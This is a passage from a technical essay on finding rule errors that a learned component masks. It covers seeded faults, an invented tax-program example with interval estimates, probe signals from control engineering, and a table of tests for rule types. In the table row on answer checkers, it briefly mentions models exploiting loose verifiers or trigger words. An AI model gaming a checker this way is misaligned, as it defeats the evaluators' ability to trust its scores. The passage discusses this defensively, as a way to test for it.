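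Andrews (2005) found that in ordinary software, mutants generated by standard operators were similar to real faults, but faults seeded by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. A team that invents subtle rule errors may therefore underestimate how good its tests are.

Copying errors from the team's own bug reports could have the opposite effect, because those reports contain only errors that somebody noticed and omit the masked ones. Using both sources and reporting the results separately would show roughly how much the choice of source matters.

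### An invented example

Suppose a network reads invoices and a hand-written program calculates the tax. The team writes 20 versions of the program, each with one error, such as a missing exemption. It trains the system five times with each faulty version and five times with the current program, for 105 runs in total. Scores normally vary by about 0.5 points between runs, so the team counts an error as visible if it changes the average acceptance score by more than 1 point.

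Six errors are visible, and the other 14 leave the score within its normal variation. The masked share is 14/20, or 70%. With only 20 errors this figure is quite uncertain, and Wilson's method gives a 95% interval for it. If p is the observed share, n is the number of errors and z is 1.96, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

This gives about 48% to 85%. The team may conclude that its acceptance score would probably miss about half or more of such errors, so a good score is weak evidence that the program is right.

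To see how weak, suppose the team had thought there was a 30% chance that the program contained such an error, and that a correct program always passes. After a pass, the chance is

0.3 × 0.7 ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7) = 23%

Using the two ends of the interval instead of 70% gives an answer of 17% or 27%, so the team has learned very little from the acceptance test.

The team can't conclude that its program has a 70% chance of containing an error. All 20 wrong versions were made from the current program, so they share any mistake it already has, and the comparison can't reveal that mistake. The interval is also valid only if the 20 errors resemble a random sample of the errors programmers make. If ten of them concern the same exemption, the uncertainty is larger than the interval shows.

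The team should next find out why each of the 14 errors was masked. Some may never affect a tax bill, perhaps because another line of the program already handles the exemption. If three never do, the team should exclude them, which makes the masked share 11 of 17, or 65%. For the rest, the team can check the program's output against separate records of the correct tax to see whether the network compensates for the error or the acceptance test contains the same error.

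Testing more errors would improve the estimate more than repeating runs with the same ones. If 56 of 80 errors were masked, the interval would narrow to between 59% and 79%, but the test would need 405 runs instead of 105. At three hours per run on one machine, that would take about seven weeks instead of 13 days.

For a large language model, even 20 retrainings may be too expensive. A smaller model could be tested instead, but the results may not apply to the larger one. Qwen and OLMo responded very differently to some of the same verifier errors.

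### Probe signals in control engineering

Control engineers have a similar problem, because feedback can hide a fault. Suppose a room loses 1 kilowatt of heat and has a 2-kilowatt heater, so the thermostat keeps the heater on half the time. If the heater weakens to 1.6 kilowatts, the thermostat keeps it on 62.5% of the time, and the room stays just as warm.

A simple test is to leave the heater on for a few minutes. A healthy heater supplies 1 kilowatt more than the room loses, while the weak one supplies only 0.6 kilowatts more, so the room warms at 60% of the expected speed. The fault would also appear on a night when the room loses 1.8 kilowatts, but the room would already be getting cold.

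*Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) distinguishes passive diagnosis, which uses measurements from routine operation, from active diagnosis, which adds a test signal purely to find faults. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian, 2025) gives the example of tapping a car's brakes lightly to expose a fault that doesn't show in normal driving.

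*Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) describes a simulated feedback system that holds two outputs near fixed targets. Routine data were not enough to tell reliably which of several models, healthy or faulty, described the system. With a small added signal, the paper's method identified the right model after 400 time steps, while the outputs stayed close to their targets.

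Probes also help when noise hides a small fault. Münster, Brøndt and colleagues (2026), in *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults*, simulated a chain of six masses and springs in which three springs lost 0.5% of their stiffness. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, ordinary vibration revealed the fault in 62% of runs when the fault began early and 36% when it began late. The best probe raised these figures to 100% and 99%. When the springs lost 5% of their stiffness, ordinary vibration revealed the fault in every run.

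In a harder version, one spring weakened by 0.5% and the load changed over time. The best probe revealed an early fault in 68% of runs when it had to cover all six springs, and in 88% when the designers knew which spring was damaged. Ordinary vibration revealed it in 15%.

*Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) warns that the signals probes add can interfere with the system's normal task or its safety limits. It is therefore best to try probes in a simulator first where possible.

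### Testing beyond the learned correction

For a learned system, a probe is an input where the learned part probably can't offset the suspected error. In the toy example with the limited correction, any input above 1 would work. For the adder that adds 2 too much, any pair containing a zero works. If a shared network reads both digits and the adder adds only 1 too much, pairs of equal digits work better. In the warehouse, closing the long aisle would force the robot towards the oil.

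A hidden rule error typically appears as a sudden drop in accuracy under conditions unlike the training data. But neural networks often do badly there even when the rule is right. Running the rule alone on the same inputs helps separate the two causes. If the rule gives the right answer and the whole system doesn't, the network caused the error.

Probes need correct answers for unusual cases, which may be expensive to collect. They also miss errors that the learned part can correct everywhere, such as the adder modulo 10 that adds 2 too much. If the system keeps learning while in use, the team should keep the probes out of its training data, or it may learn to correct the error on them too.

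The team can grade the probes on the retrained copies from the invented tax example. If a set of unusual invoices exposes nine of the 14 masked errors, the masked share falls from 70% to 25%, with an interval of 11% to 47%. That estimate is too optimistic if the team chose the invoices with those errors in mind, so the team should set aside some seeded errors for a final check.

### Which tests suit which rules

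The table suggests where to start testing each kind of fixed rule. The second test listed for a rule is sometimes one used in an earlier case, such as removing a filter or comparing a reward with a coin toss.

| Fixed rule | First test | Second test | Useful error to seed | What both tests can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation with a learned correction | Run the equation alone on measured cases | Plot the correction, then try extreme inputs | Wrong coefficient or missing term | Errors in quantities nobody can measure |
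| Program that uses a network's concepts | Feed it the true concepts | Replace it with a program that shares no code with it | Wrong constant or missing case | Errors in cases that nobody labelled |
| Cost limit | Compare the coded cost with a separate meter | Run scripted behaviour whose cost is known | Wrong unit | Harm that neither the code nor the meter counts |
| Safety filter | Run a reckless scripted policy through it | Remove it, or move the system to a new setting | Hazard missing from the map | Hazards the testers don't know about |
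| Answer checker | Submit right and wrong answers near each threshold | Compare training with random rewards, and have a trusted checker mark some answers | Loose tolerance or trigger word | Tricks that only a different model finds |
| Rubric or constitution | Have people judge answers without it | Compare how different developers' models interpret it | Missing or reversed criterion | Gaps that every reader fills in the same way |
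| Schema or other rule in a prompt | Check it against the real database or policy | Swap it for another valid one | Wrong name | Errors in parts the model rarely needs |
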